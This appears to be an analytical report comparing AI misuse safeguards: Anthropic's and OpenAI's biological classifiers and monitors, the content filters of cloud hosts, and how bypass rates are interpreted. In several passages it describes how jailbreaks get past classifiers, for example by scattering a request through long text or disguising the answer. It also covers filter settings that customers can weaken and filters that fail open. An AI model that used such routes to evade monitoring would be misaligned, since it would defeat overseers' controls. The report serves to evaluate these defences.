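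The makers of both tests had left out the most dangerous material to avoid publishing it, so blocking every question was not the aim. Many of the remaining questions lie outside what the classifiers should block, and a higher score could simply mean more obstruction of legitimate biology. A third test, closer to the real threat, used material from an internal trial about planning a biological attack, and the classifiers blocked all of it. But Anthropic designed both the trial and the classifiers, so this result shows only that the classifiers cover the dangers Anthropic had thought of.

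Classifiers inconvenience harmless users more when their rules are broader. When Sharma and colleagues improved their method and applied it to chemical weapons alone, the classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the share of Claude.ai traffic refused. With the broader CBRN rules from the first red-teaming programme, the figure was about 1.74%.

The burden on scientists is much heavier than these averages suggest, because most people never ask about advanced biology. In an Anthropic experiment on repairing classifiers after an attack, the classifiers wrongly flagged 17.9% of a set of graduate-level biology questions before the repair and 21.5% after it. A host with many biotechnology customers would have a much higher false positive rate than the average for a general chatbot, unless it exempted vetted users, as Anthropic does.

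### Cheaper designs and who can run them

The improved 2025 classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Further testing showed that attackers could get a request past the input classifier by scattering it through a long, harmless-looking text. They could also have the model disguise its answer so that an output classifier without access to the question wouldn't flag it.

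Such attacks can also make the model's answers less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried two of them on Claude Opus 4 with a test of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

Their answer to both weaknesses was an "exchange classifier", which reads the model's answer together with the question. It was more robust but cost half as much again as the older pair. They then put a small classifier in front to check everything, leaving a larger one to examine only the roughly 10% of traffic that looked suspicious. In the final design, a linear probe replaces the small classifier. The probe reads calculations that the model performs anyway, so running it costs almost nothing. It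 sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and classifier together performed better than either alone, and better than a pair of ordinary classifiers. Their outputs differed more often than those of two classifiers, which suggests that they miss different attacks. A second layer adds the most protection when it catches attacks that the first misses.

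| Design | Computing cost compared with the older pair | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

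A jailbreak counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave. Anthropic reports in its own summary that the final design needs about 1% more computing power.

The final design clearly improves on cost, but its other gains are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues contrast its refusal rate of 0.05%, or 1 request in 2,000, with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But when they measured the older type of system themselves, it refused only 0.073% of requests, and the two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. These figures also include correct refusals, so they don't measure false positives alone.

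The jailbreak counts are also too small to show that the final design is more robust than the one before it. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce one or two serious jailbreaks, and they produced one. No participant found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions against either design. However, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier design, using automated tools and considerable effort. A bounty programme that ends without a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

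Other developers have taken similar approaches. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which appeared in the same month as *Constitutional Classifiers++*, discusses probes as an alternative that takes less compute than having another language model read the full output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes similar classifiers and reports that the company has to train and tune them separately for each model because the models' internal patterns differ.

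This favours whoever runs the model, because a host that only passes requests on to the developer's service cannot attach a probe. Such a host could still use the two-stage design that reads only text, which takes about eight times as much computation as the version with a probe. Either way, the host would need its own rules, training data and attack tests for each danger. For example, the probes in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) detect a fixed set of cyber misuses in one model, and extending them to biological weapons would require new data, policies and evaluations. Anthropic keeps the details of its biological threat models private, so a host would have to work out much of this with its own experts.

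### Where the assurance is weaker

The public challenge is Anthropic's most striking evidence, but it tested a different system from the one Anthropic deployed. Anthropic acknowledges that the deployed classifiers were smaller and designed to produce fewer false positives, so they may be easier to defeat. Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers were consistently more robust.

The challenge also covered a different subject, chemical weapons, whereas the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 initially covered only biological ones, according to Anthropic. Results can vary widely even within one subject. In the first red-teaming programme, four reports answered the question that was hardest to get answered, and more than 30 answered the easiest. If a real attacker's questions resembled the easy ones, the classifiers would protect less well than the overall figures suggest.

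The focus is deliberately narrow because this keeps false positives down and gives most users no reason to look for a jailbreak. But it leaves every other danger to other safeguards, so a host could not cite these results as evidence about cyberattacks, or even about a kind of biological weapon that Anthropic had not prioritised.

The most important assumption is that an attacker needs long-lasting help. Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, because it would find and fix such jailbreaks quickly. That would seriously hinder someone who needs guidance every week for months, but someone who needs one good plan could wait for a day when a jailbreak is available. Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker when a small amount of guidance is enough. It thinks such cases are less likely and provisionally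 left them out of its main analysis, but admits that it could not be confident about this.

### OpenAI's layers for biology

OpenAI adopted a similar design for models it treats as High capability in biology, starting with ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and then GPT-5 in August. It applied the safeguards to both as a precaution, without definitive evidence that either model had reached the threshold.

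OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes several layers of safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI trains the model to refuse all help with biological weapons and to give only general answers on topics with both peaceful and harmful uses. Outside the model, a fast classifier flags conversations about biology. A slower reasoning model then checks the flagged content against a list of biological threats to determine whether the user may see it. These checks cover the user's messages, the results of external tools and the final answer. OpenAI also scans conversations to find suspicious accounts and can ban their owners.

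OpenAI's fast first-stage classifier checks whether a message is about biology, while the first stage of Anthropic's newer system checks for signs of harm. Detecting a topic is easier, but it sends every ordinary biology question on to the second stage, which uses more compute. In both systems, anything the first stage misses never reaches the second.

OpenAI reported that the fast classifier caught 96% of conversations about biology. On a deliberately hard test, the reasoning model caught 83.8% of the content it should have blocked, and 64.7% of its flags were correct. OpenAI chose to accept more false positives in exchange for fewer misses. If both catch rates held for the same traffic and the misses were unrelated, the two stages together would stop about 80% of these hard cases. OpenAI measured these rates for ChatGPT agent and did not repeat the tests for GPT-5, which used the same monitoring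 models.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5's training without the surrounding safeguards. The reasoning version responded safely to 92.1% of challenging prompts from red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. OpenAI says the other safeguards have to handle the remaining 7.9%.

In red-teaming, nineteen biologists spent about 380 hours trying to jailbreak an OpenAI model and filed 46 reports. OpenAI judged that three contained information of practical use for weapons development, and that its monitor would have blocked all three. The AI Security Institute, which had inside information about the safeguards, found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusals without making its answers worse. The monitor flagged the resulting answers, but one jailbreak got past every layer. OpenAI began fixing it and argued that anyone developing it in practice would have triggered many warnings and eventually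 a ban.

By September 2026, OpenAI had added more safeguards around the model. In higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra, classifiers that read the model's internal activity can pause an answer while a separate check assesses whether it is harmful. Astra's monitors also block some dual-use help that the model's training allows, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. Vetted organisations can apply for wider access. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them, so that an attack that defeats one is less likely to defeat the other.

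SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered the rest, although SecureBio had noted when testing GPT-5.6 Sol that such answers vary greatly in how dangerous they are. The system also wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

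### Could the classifiers work without refusals?

Both companies present their classifiers as a supplement to training rather than a replacement for it. Anthropic counts both the model's training to avoid harm and the classifiers on inputs and outputs toward the requirement for several defensive layers. OpenAI writes that it does "not rely solely" on training and describes its monitors as an addition to it.

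Some evidence nevertheless suggests that the classifiers provide most of the protection. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from their first red-teaming programme against different versions of the system. About 16% succeeded against a helpful-only model, and refusal training lowered this to about 14%. Adding an input classifier to the trained model cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

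OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the surrounding safeguards, the model refused only 5.8% of a set of jailbreaks seeking high-risk biological help. Customers had been using this model with little except those safeguards to stop such attacks.

Both comparisons make refusals look weaker than they are, because attackers designed the prompts to get past them. The participants in Sharma and colleagues' study attacked a model that already had refusal training, and many reworded their questions so heavily that even the helpful-only model rarely gave a harmful answer. OpenAI used other models to generate attacks aimed specifically at its GPT models. On a less adversarial set of severe biological requests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's own responses scored 0.943 out of 1 for safety.

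Sharma and colleagues' comparison also omits the setup most relevant to whether classifiers can replace a model's own safeguards: a helpful-only model surrounded by classifiers. The 0.5% figure can't be used as an estimate for that setup. A model without refusals would answer blunt questions, which the classifiers should catch easily, but it would also readily help an attacker disguise its answers. The attacker would only need to get past the classifiers and could use simpler prompts, which would probably degrade the answers less. Some of the protection credited to the classifiers may therefore depend on the model's refusals.

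Refusals also remain in place when the outer layer fails. Anthropic plans for periods when its output classifiers are down and harmful questions get answered, and it considers such a period somewhat worse than a universal jailbreak in circulation. If the model never refused, anyone could exploit that period just by asking.

A developer that relies on classifiers because its model refuses badly can no longer argue that better training is out of reach. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had trained against automated attackers, refused 97.3% of the same biological jailbreaks, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in that training, so Astra had not just memorised the attacks.

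## General cloud content filters and the customer's settings

Anthropic and OpenAI built their biological classifiers to detect help with particular weapons. Microsoft Foundry, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud offer their own, more general content filters, which businesses use to keep hate speech, pornography and threats out of their applications. None of the three platforms has an adjustable filter category for CBRN weapons or offensive hacking. Customers can weaken most of the existing categories. On Bedrock, and for current Gemini models on Google Cloud, those categories block nothing until a customer turns them on.

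### How the filters score text

The filters differ in what they look for, what their scores mean and whether they run by default.

| | Microsoft Foundry | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud, for Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm categories | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct | Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content, dangerous content |
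| What the score measures | Severity | Confidence | Probability and severity |
| Starting position | On, blocking medium severity and above | No guardrail until the customer creates one | Off for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models |
| Switching a category off | Usually needs Microsoft's approval | The customer's choice | The customer's choice |

Foundry's classifiers grade every prompt and answer as safe, low, medium or high in severity for each category. By default, Microsoft blocks anything graded medium or high. It also runs one detector for jailbreak attempts in prompts and two for protected material in answers, one covering known text such as song lyrics and the other covering source code from public repositories. When a filter blocks a prompt, the customer's application receives an error that names the category.

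Google gives an answer two scores from 0 to 1 in each category, one for how likely it is to be harmful and one for how severe the harm might be. It sorts the scores into four bands from negligible to high. Under the default method for software developers, a filter blocks an answer if either score reaches the chosen band. Google's *Safety and content filters* gives the example of an answer that scored 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content and 0.43 for severity. Even the most lenient blocking setting would block this answer, because its probability score alone falls in the high band.

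Bedrock's filters rate how likely a passage is to contain harmful content, not how severe that content is. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a passage rated "high" for hate very probably contains hate, but the hate may be mild. A customer who sets filter strength to low blocks only passages rated with high confidence, and raising it to high also blocks those rated with less confidence.

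"Medium" therefore refers to the severity of the content on Foundry and to the classifier's confidence on Bedrock. The settings run in opposite directions, since a low threshold on Foundry is the strictest choice and low strength on Bedrock is the most lenient. Microsoft reverses the labels in its own overview of guardrails, where it calls the low threshold "least restrictive" and the high one "most restrictive", although it explains in the same table that low flags everything from low severity upwards and high flags only the most severe content. A customer who relied on those labels would loosen the filter while trying to tighten it.

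All three hosts also let customers have harmful text labeled instead of blocked. On Bedrock, for example, the customer chooses between "Block" and "Detect". Labels help a business apply its own rules or test a filter before enforcing it. But the labeled answer still reaches the customer's application, so a label doesn't stop a customer who wants the harmful answer.

### Categories compared with capability thresholds

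Filter categories classify text by what it contains, so they don't measure what a person can do with a model's help, which is how capability thresholds are defined. A filter may give a high violence score to a graphic battle scene that teaches nobody anything, and score as safe a dry laboratory protocol that supplies the step a novice was missing.

Microsoft has added several categories to Foundry's guardrails, which now cover twelve risks. The new categories address personal information, malicious instructions hidden in documents, answers that the source material doesn't support, and agents (models that carry out tasks using other software) that stray from their task. None of them addresses weapons of mass destruction or help with hacking.

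The other two hosts come closer, each with a category that could catch an openly criminal request for a biological weapon. Google's "dangerous content" category includes instructions for harmful acts and weapons, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* defines Bedrock's "misconduct" category as covering information about criminal activity and about harming or defrauding people.

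These categories are broad, though, so one setting covers very different dangers. Misconduct, for example, includes both fraud and mass murder. A bank that lowers the misconduct filter so its staff can discuss scams also lowers it for weapons, because Bedrock offers no separate control for them.

Neither category fits hacking well. For customers who choose its Standard tier, AWS extends the filters to code, where they look for harmful content in comments, variable and function names, and stretches of text. That could catch abuse written into a program, but a working attack tool can have ordinary variable names, and checking the text in a program is different from judging what it does when it runs. Google sells a separate screening service, Model Armor, which includes malware detection, but recognising a malicious file is also different from judging whether an answer would help someone break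 into a network.

Google says that every Gemini model has built-in protections against severe harms, including cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, and that customers can't disable them. It doesn't explain how much of this protection comes from the model's training and how much from filters. The fixed filters it names individually cover only prohibited content (usually child sexual abuse material) and sensitive personal data.

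Google's *Safety (Responsible AI)* is more modest about the default protection. It describes the protection as a baseline against child sexual abuse material and the reproduction of copyrighted text, and warns that motivated attackers may still succeed with jailbreaks. It recommends the default settings for "workflows where no malicious input is expected", but a required safeguard has to work when somebody intends harm. Google may have internal evidence that the built-in protections meet its own framework, but another developer couldn't rely on them for a model it sells through Google Cloud. For example, the image classifier that Google Cloud runs for Claude does not check the model's answers.

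### A polite question about a pathogen

Suppose somebody asks, courteously and in technical language, how to carry out a laboratory procedure with a dangerous pathogen. They mention no victim and no wish to hurt anyone. On Foundry, with the default settings, the question would meet these filters:

- Hate: this category concerns attacks on people because of their identity, so it should not fire.
- Sexual content and self-harm: neither has any connection with the question.
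- Violence: this is the only harm category with a plausible claim. Microsoft's definition of medium severity includes seeking instructions for a violent act that could cause mass harm. But the question presents itself as laboratory work, and Microsoft rates violence-related terms in medical and scientific contexts as safe.
- Jailbreak attempts: the detector looks for attempts to make the model break its rules. A plain question isn't one.
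- Protected material: if the model's answer repeated a published article word for word, this detector might fire, but because of the copying rather than the danger.

If the violence filter works as Microsoft describes, it grades the question safe and lets it through. A stricter threshold would not change that, because Microsoft labels text graded safe but never filters it. A classifier doesn't always follow its written definition, though, and this one might react to the pathogen's name.

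On Google Cloud, the dangerous-content filter might flag the answer as weapon instructions, but for current Gemini models it is off unless the customer turns it on. On Bedrock, the misconduct filter would have to detect a crime in a question that doesn't mention one, and it runs only if the customer has created a guardrail that includes it.

A host can't conclude from a long record of low violence scores that its customers get little dangerous help. If a model gives one user an expert answer and another an answer full of errors, both calm and technical, the two answers get about the same violence score, although only the expert one provides uplift. The score would barely change if the host replaced a weak model with one far above the capability threshold.

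### What customers may change on Foundry

Microsoft states that "all safety policies are configurable", and every customer may set the filter thresholds to low, medium or high. Turning the guardrails partly or fully off, however, requires Microsoft's approval, and Microsoft accepts applications only from customers and partners that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme.

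Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, a guide from early 2025, describes the same division in more detail. Labelling harmful content without blocking it also required approval, but any customer could turn off the jailbreak detector without approval. Microsoft's current approval rule doesn't mention this exception.

So Foundry sets a low minimum level of filtering for ordinary customers. A customer can choose the high threshold, which lets medium-severity content through, without needing approval. Microsoft's definition of medium severity includes text giving instructions for a violent act "that can result in individual or mass harm". Even if a question about a pathogen were explicit enough to reach medium severity, the customer could let it through.

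A guardrail that a customer assigns to an agent completely replaces the one on the underlying model. If a company's security team puts a strict filter on a model and another team builds an agent with a laxer one, the laxer filter applies. An agent's guardrail may also leave out checks on the requests the agent sends to other software and on the results that come back, and then nothing scans that traffic for violence.

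### Opt-in filters on Bedrock and Google Cloud

Bedrock customers build their own guardrails. According to AWS's *Create your guardrail*, each must contain at least one filter, but that filter could be a list of forbidden words such as competitors' names. We therefore can't infer much about which harms are blocked from the fact that a customer uses a guardrail. The content filters also don't check the reasoning a model may write before its answer, so dangerous detail could reach users if an application shows them that reasoning. AWS's abuse detection operates separately from these guardrails.

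Google offers two settings that block nothing, and oddly, the default gives the customer less information about harm than the one with restricted access. From Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, the default is "OFF", which returns no safety scores. "BLOCK_NONE" returns the scores, but Google restricts who may use it on some models.

Google also ties each adjustable filter to a model version and does not update it after that version's release. This spares businesses from unexpected changes in what the filter blocks. But it would be a serious defect in a required safeguard, since Anthropic's 2025 standard depended on finding and fixing jailbreaks quickly. Google would have to wait for the next model to fix a weak filter, while customers kept using the old model.

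### Enforcement across an organisation

Teams in large companies often have separate cloud accounts, and a central security department may not trust them all to choose sensible settings. In April 2026 AWS made a central control generally available. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*, a company's management account can impose one guardrail on every request from its other accounts. Those accounts cannot edit the imposed version.

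If a team adds its own guardrail to the company's, both apply, and the stricter setting wins where they overlap. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) describes several ways that gaps can remain. The administrator has to set up enforcement in every region where the company wants it. Applications can also tag which parts of a prompt the guardrail should check, so AWS advises administrators to have the guardrail ignore those tags if they want to prevent teams from bypassing it. But the sample policy beside that advice honours the tags. When AWS released the feature, it also let customers exclude particular models from enforcement.

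Google offers something similar through Model Armor. An administrator can set minimum requirements, called floor settings, for the whole organisation, a folder of projects or a single project. In a July 2025 version of Google's *Model Armor floor settings*, the policy lower in this hierarchy took precedence in a conflict, so anyone with permission to set a project's policy could weaken the minimum set for its folder or organisation. Administrators could also choose to detect violations without blocking them.

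Bedrock's rule is much better suited to a required safeguard, because adding a guardrail can only make the protection stricter. But the customer's management account imposes the guardrail. This lets companies restrain their own staff, but a company that wants dangerous help can choose not to use it.

### Deployments with no working filter

Some requests reach a model without any content filter, even on Foundry. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* describes a simple switch in the older Foundry portal that turns off filtering for certain models from Microsoft's catalogue. Filtering also doesn't run on these models when customers connect through an interface other than Microsoft's standard one, unless they add filtering separately. Both gaps apply to only one way of deploying a model, but they mean a developer can't assume its model has the same protection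 every way customers can reach it on one host's platform.

Filters can also fail while switched on. If Foundry's filtering system is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering", according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response carries an error message, which Microsoft advises customers to check for. An honest business can use that message to withhold the answer from its user, but a customer seeking the harmful answer would ignore it.

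Letting requests through during a filter outage is reasonable for a shop's chatbot, because blocking them would shut down the whole service and most unfiltered answers would be harmless. It would be hard to defend if the filter replaced the model's refusals.

### How often the filters err

Microsoft, AWS and Google publish detailed guides to configuring these filters, but the guides don't include rates for how often the filters miss harmful content or block harmless content. Google acknowledges that its adjustable filters may sometimes make either error, but also calls them robust against jailbreaks because they are independent of the model. Independence helps, but skilled attackers still got past Anthropic's classifiers, which are also separate programs.

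Microsoft specifically trained and tested its four text classifiers in eight languages, including English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. It warns that quality may vary in other languages and tells customers to do their own testing.

False positives can disrupt customers' ordinary work. Rehman (2025), in *Default Content Filters Blocking Legitimate Personal Data in Real-Time GPT Bots*, reported that Azure's filters sometimes blocked or changed phone numbers that his company's bots needed, which left transcripts missing from emails and wrong values in text messages. A Microsoft moderator replied that the default filters can block such legitimate input and suggested a custom filter, but said that fully overriding the default requires approval. One complaint can't establish how common these errors are.

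There is also little evidence that these filters ever interrupt dangerous work. Filters stopped Amazon's Nova Premier in one hacking exercise, but that single case doesn't show how often they catch such work or whether a persistent attacker would have found a way around them.

To test whether a platform's filter can stand in for the safeguards of a model at a capability threshold, a tester would need questions whose answers experts judge would give uplift, along with harmless questions from working scientists to measure false positives. A good score on a general benchmark of hate and violence would not be enough. The tester would also have to use the weakest setting open to an ordinary customer, since a result at the default setting is little evidence of how the filter performs for customers who have changed it. Sample size also matters, because a filter that blocked all of 100 dangerous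 questions could still have a true miss rate as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence, even if those questions were representative of what attackers would ask.

### The case for adjustable filters

Microsoft's severity definitions are a strong reason to let customers change the settings. At the low severity level, the sexual category includes medical prescriptions and diagnoses, and the self-harm category includes people describing their experiences and seeking professional help. A health service that chose the strictest threshold could block messages from its own patients.

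Even the default threshold can block legitimate content. Medium-severity violence includes references to the Holocaust and known mass shootings that neither endorse nor glorify them, as well as images of autopsies and crime scenes. A history teacher, a news organisation or a forensic laboratory would have good reason to choose a more lenient setting. Google's scoring creates a similar problem. Its documentation gives medical discussions that mention violence as an example of text with a low probability of harm but high severity, and under the default method a high severity score is enough to trigger a block.

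A moderation company that uses a model to sort abusive posts has to put those posts in the prompt, so a filter on hateful input blocks the material the model is meant to assess. These customers need content to be labeled rather than blocked. Google recommends the "BLOCK_NONE" setting to applications that already have their own moderation system.

Security requests are harder to filter because someone looking for a flaw to fix often needs much of the same help as someone looking for one to exploit. OpenAI therefore reduces classifier refusals for vetted defenders on tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and analysing malware, but still blocks some malicious activities for them.

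### Why a required safeguard needs a fixed floor

The arguments for adjustable filters are strongest when the customer bears most of the consequences. A company that loosens the sexual-content filter on a fiction app risks upsetting its users and damaging its reputation, and it knows its audience better than the host does. But the victims of a biological attack would mostly be strangers to the company whose account supplied the help, so the company has much less reason to weigh their safety correctly, and in the worst case the customer is the attacker.

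A safety argument should therefore use a filter's catch rate at the weakest setting that an unvetted customer can choose. Suppose a filter catches 99% of dangerous requests by default, but any customer can turn it off. It may still catch 99% of those requests from an attacker who can only use another company's application and can't change its settings, but an attacker who opens an account can turn it off, and then it catches nothing. A filter that an attacker can disable does not prevent the reliable elicitation that Amazon's framework addresses, however accurate the filter is.

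Customers can add a missing category. AWS lets them define topics to block, and Microsoft's *Foundry Safety* advertises custom content filters. Google suggests using a second, cheaper Gemini model to judge prompts and answers against the customer's own rules. These tools could help an honest business whose users might misuse its application, but they are optional, and a retailer with a shopping assistant can't reasonably be expected to know which details of virology are dangerous.

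The host or the model's developer would have to provide the minimum filter instead. It would need a separate category for each danger the framework covers, so that a bank could relax its rules on fraud without weakening those on weapons. Customers could tighten the filter but not loosen it, and the stricter rule would apply in any conflict. The filter would also have to cover every region, interface and agent that customers could use to reach the model. If it were the only protection, the service would have to withhold answers whenever the filter failed.

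A host could impose a guardrail on its customers largely with existing mechanisms. Google already runs filters for child sexual abuse material that no customer can disable, and AWS already lets a company impose a guardrail that its own teams cannot edit. But the host would still need a classifier that recognises dangerous requests, because the current violence filter would miss a politely worded one even if customers could not turn the filter off.

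The burden of a fixed floor would fall mostly on legitimate biologists. A host that applied one broad rule to every model would obstruct them even when they used models too weak to be dangerous. The host could limit the floor to models at or near a capability threshold and exempt vetted organisations. These exemptions could work like OpenAI's arrangement for security researchers, in which approval widens what people may do without removing every block.

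The general filters also don't have to provide the minimum protection. If the developer's own classifiers run on every request and customers can't turn them off, the platform's settings for hate and violence can stay as flexible as businesses want. Microsoft describes its controls in much this way. When it announced one new model on Foundry, it wrote that the platform "complements that model-level work" with content filtering, access controls and monitoring.

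## Jailbreaks and what a bypass rate means

Even a filter that no customer can switch off lets some attacks through. Testers usually report the share of harmful attempts that get past the safeguards, called the bypass rate, or the share blocked. A host can't tell from either number whether it has met a framework's requirement. A system that blocks 99.5% of attempts might stop almost every novice, or it might still give a patient novice everything they need. That depends on how much effort a bypass takes, whether the same bypass works across a whole subject, how much of the model's ability remains when it is used, and how long it keeps working.

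### How much two layers overlap

Suppose refusal training misses 10% of harmful attempts and a filter misses 5%. The combined rate is:

share that passes both = share the refusals miss × share of *those* that the filter also misses

Suppose a model's refusals miss 10% of harmful requests and the platform's filter misses 5%. If the filter's misses are unrelated to the model's, 0.5% of harmful requests get past both (0.10 × 0.05). But a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get it past the filter. If the filter misses half of the requests that the refusals miss, 5% get past both (0.10 × 0.5), ten times as many.

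That is the worst case, because everything the filter misses has also got past the refusals. The separate scores would be 10% and 5% however much the two sets of failures overlapped.

| Safeguards in place | Attempts that pass | Average tries per success | Chance of at least one success in 200 independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, with unrelated misses | 0.5% | 200 | 63% |
| Both, with complete overlap | 5% | 20 | Over 99.9% |
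| Filter alone | 5% | 20 | Over 99.9% |
| Refusals alone | 10% | 10 | Over 99.9% |

When the filter's misses are unrelated to the refusals' misses, removing the refusals lets through ten times as many attempts, and removing the filter lets through twenty times as many. When the refusals miss everything the filter misses, removing the filter only doubles the number that pass, and removing the refusals makes no difference because the filter already stops everything they would have stopped. A host therefore can't tell from a filter's 5% miss rate how much protection it would lose without refusals. The 5% rate also holds only while attackers keep sending the same prompts.

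Figures in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) suggest how much the misses of two checks can overlap. OpenAI's monitor can catch a dangerous exchange from the prompt or from the model's answer. On a deliberately hard biology test, it caught 87.7% of cases from the prompt and 89.7% from the answer. If the misses were unrelated, about 1.3% of cases would escape both checks. Together the checks caught 94.8%, so 5.2% escaped.

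The overlap was far worse in cybersecurity. The prompt check missed 25.1% of cases and the answer check missed 20.2%. If those misses were unrelated, about 5% of cases would have got past both checks, but 19.4% did. Adding the prompt check to the answer check therefore caught less than one percentage point more. These comparisons assume that all the figures cover the same cases and that the overall rate counts anything either check caught. One monitor performs both checks, so their misses probably overlap more than those of refusals and a separately trained classifier would. But OpenAI measured its refusals and its monitor on different test sets, so multiplying their miss rates would not give a reliable combined rate.

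### Repeated tries and long projects

If each try has a 0.5% chance of bypassing the guardrails, 200 independent tries have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). A simple program can send 200 prompts in very little time.

Real tries are not independent. Small variations on a failed prompt will mostly fail too, while an attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than independent tries would. The host can also respond by suspending accounts. If 0.5% of tries passed and each blocked try carried a 5% chance of suspension, an attacker who couldn't open another account would have only about a 9% chance of succeeding before being suspended. If removing a layer raised the pass rate to 5%, that chance would rise to about 51%, because the host would have less time to catch the attacker.

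One answer is rarely enough to build a weapon, so it matters a great deal whether a jailbreak is universal, meaning that it works on every question. Suppose an attacker needs 30 answers from a system that blocks 99.5% of attempts in testing. If each try has an independent 0.5% chance of working, the attacker needs 6,000 tries on average. But the same bypass rate could mean that one method in 200 works every time, in which case the attacker needs roughly 200 tries to find that method and 29 more to get the remaining answers.

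Long tasks can favour the defender. An AI agent carrying out a cyberattack may take hundreds of steps, and the safeguards can check each one. If each step had a 99% chance of getting through and a single block ended the task, an agent would complete 200 steps only about 13% of the time.

OpenAI measured something close to this on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on an A100, an Nvidia AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the best jailbreak OpenAI found, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. The jailbreak therefore overcame the model's refusals with almost no loss of ability. With the safeguards on, the success rate was 10.0%, and it fell to zero after OpenAI made further fixes.

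This is useful evidence for replacing refusals with outside controls, since those controls stopped most of an attack that the model itself hardly resisted. But the zero applies to one jailbreak that OpenAI already knew about when it made the fixes, and outside testers later found others.

### How long experts need

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long a skilled person takes to find a universal jailbreak, which is closer to what a framework needs than a percentage. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Testers sought help with biological misuse while each system's safeguards were running. The first system took 10 minutes to break, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

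That is about a fortyfold improvement, but it compares only two systems. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the Institute's work, Davies (2025) called time a "pretty rough metric". The time needed depends on who is attacking and what they already know, and a technique that took seven hours to invent may take minutes to reuse.

The Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This weakens Anthropic's argument that successful jailbreaks tend to make answers worse. A host can reasonably count worse answers as an extra obstacle for novices, but not for experts.

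Protection also varied greatly by type of misuse and by developer. Davies reported that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harms. Among recent models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. The Institute attributes these differences mainly to how much work each developer put into its defences. In a public attack competition, models' scores on a test of difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

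A more capable model can be easier to attack if its defences don't improve with it. For example, the UK AI Security Institute warns that an attacker might communicate with the model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't understand. A host that puts the same small filter around every model it sells would have this problem, and it would get worse with each stronger model the host added.

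Cyber misuse remains difficult to prevent. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the Institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from verifying the final version.

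The same thing happened with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. OpenAI reports that the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, and that the jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. Some supported long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them. OpenAI worked to fix each reported jailbreak before release, but the Institute expected to find similar ones.

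These tests covered the model and its surrounding safeguards, under conditions that favoured the attackers. The testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and they saw its verdicts as they worked. A criminal without that information would probably need longer, but a well-funded group could easily put in a few hours or days of expert work. These results would therefore make it hard to argue that such a group could not reliably get help. It is easier to argue this about a novice working alone, as long as nobody publishes a working jailbreak.

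### Attacks spread over a conversation

Many tests send one prompt and score one answer, but real attackers can rephrase a refused request or approach the subject gradually. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco report published in May, compared 30,090 single-prompt attacks with 6,986 multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI.

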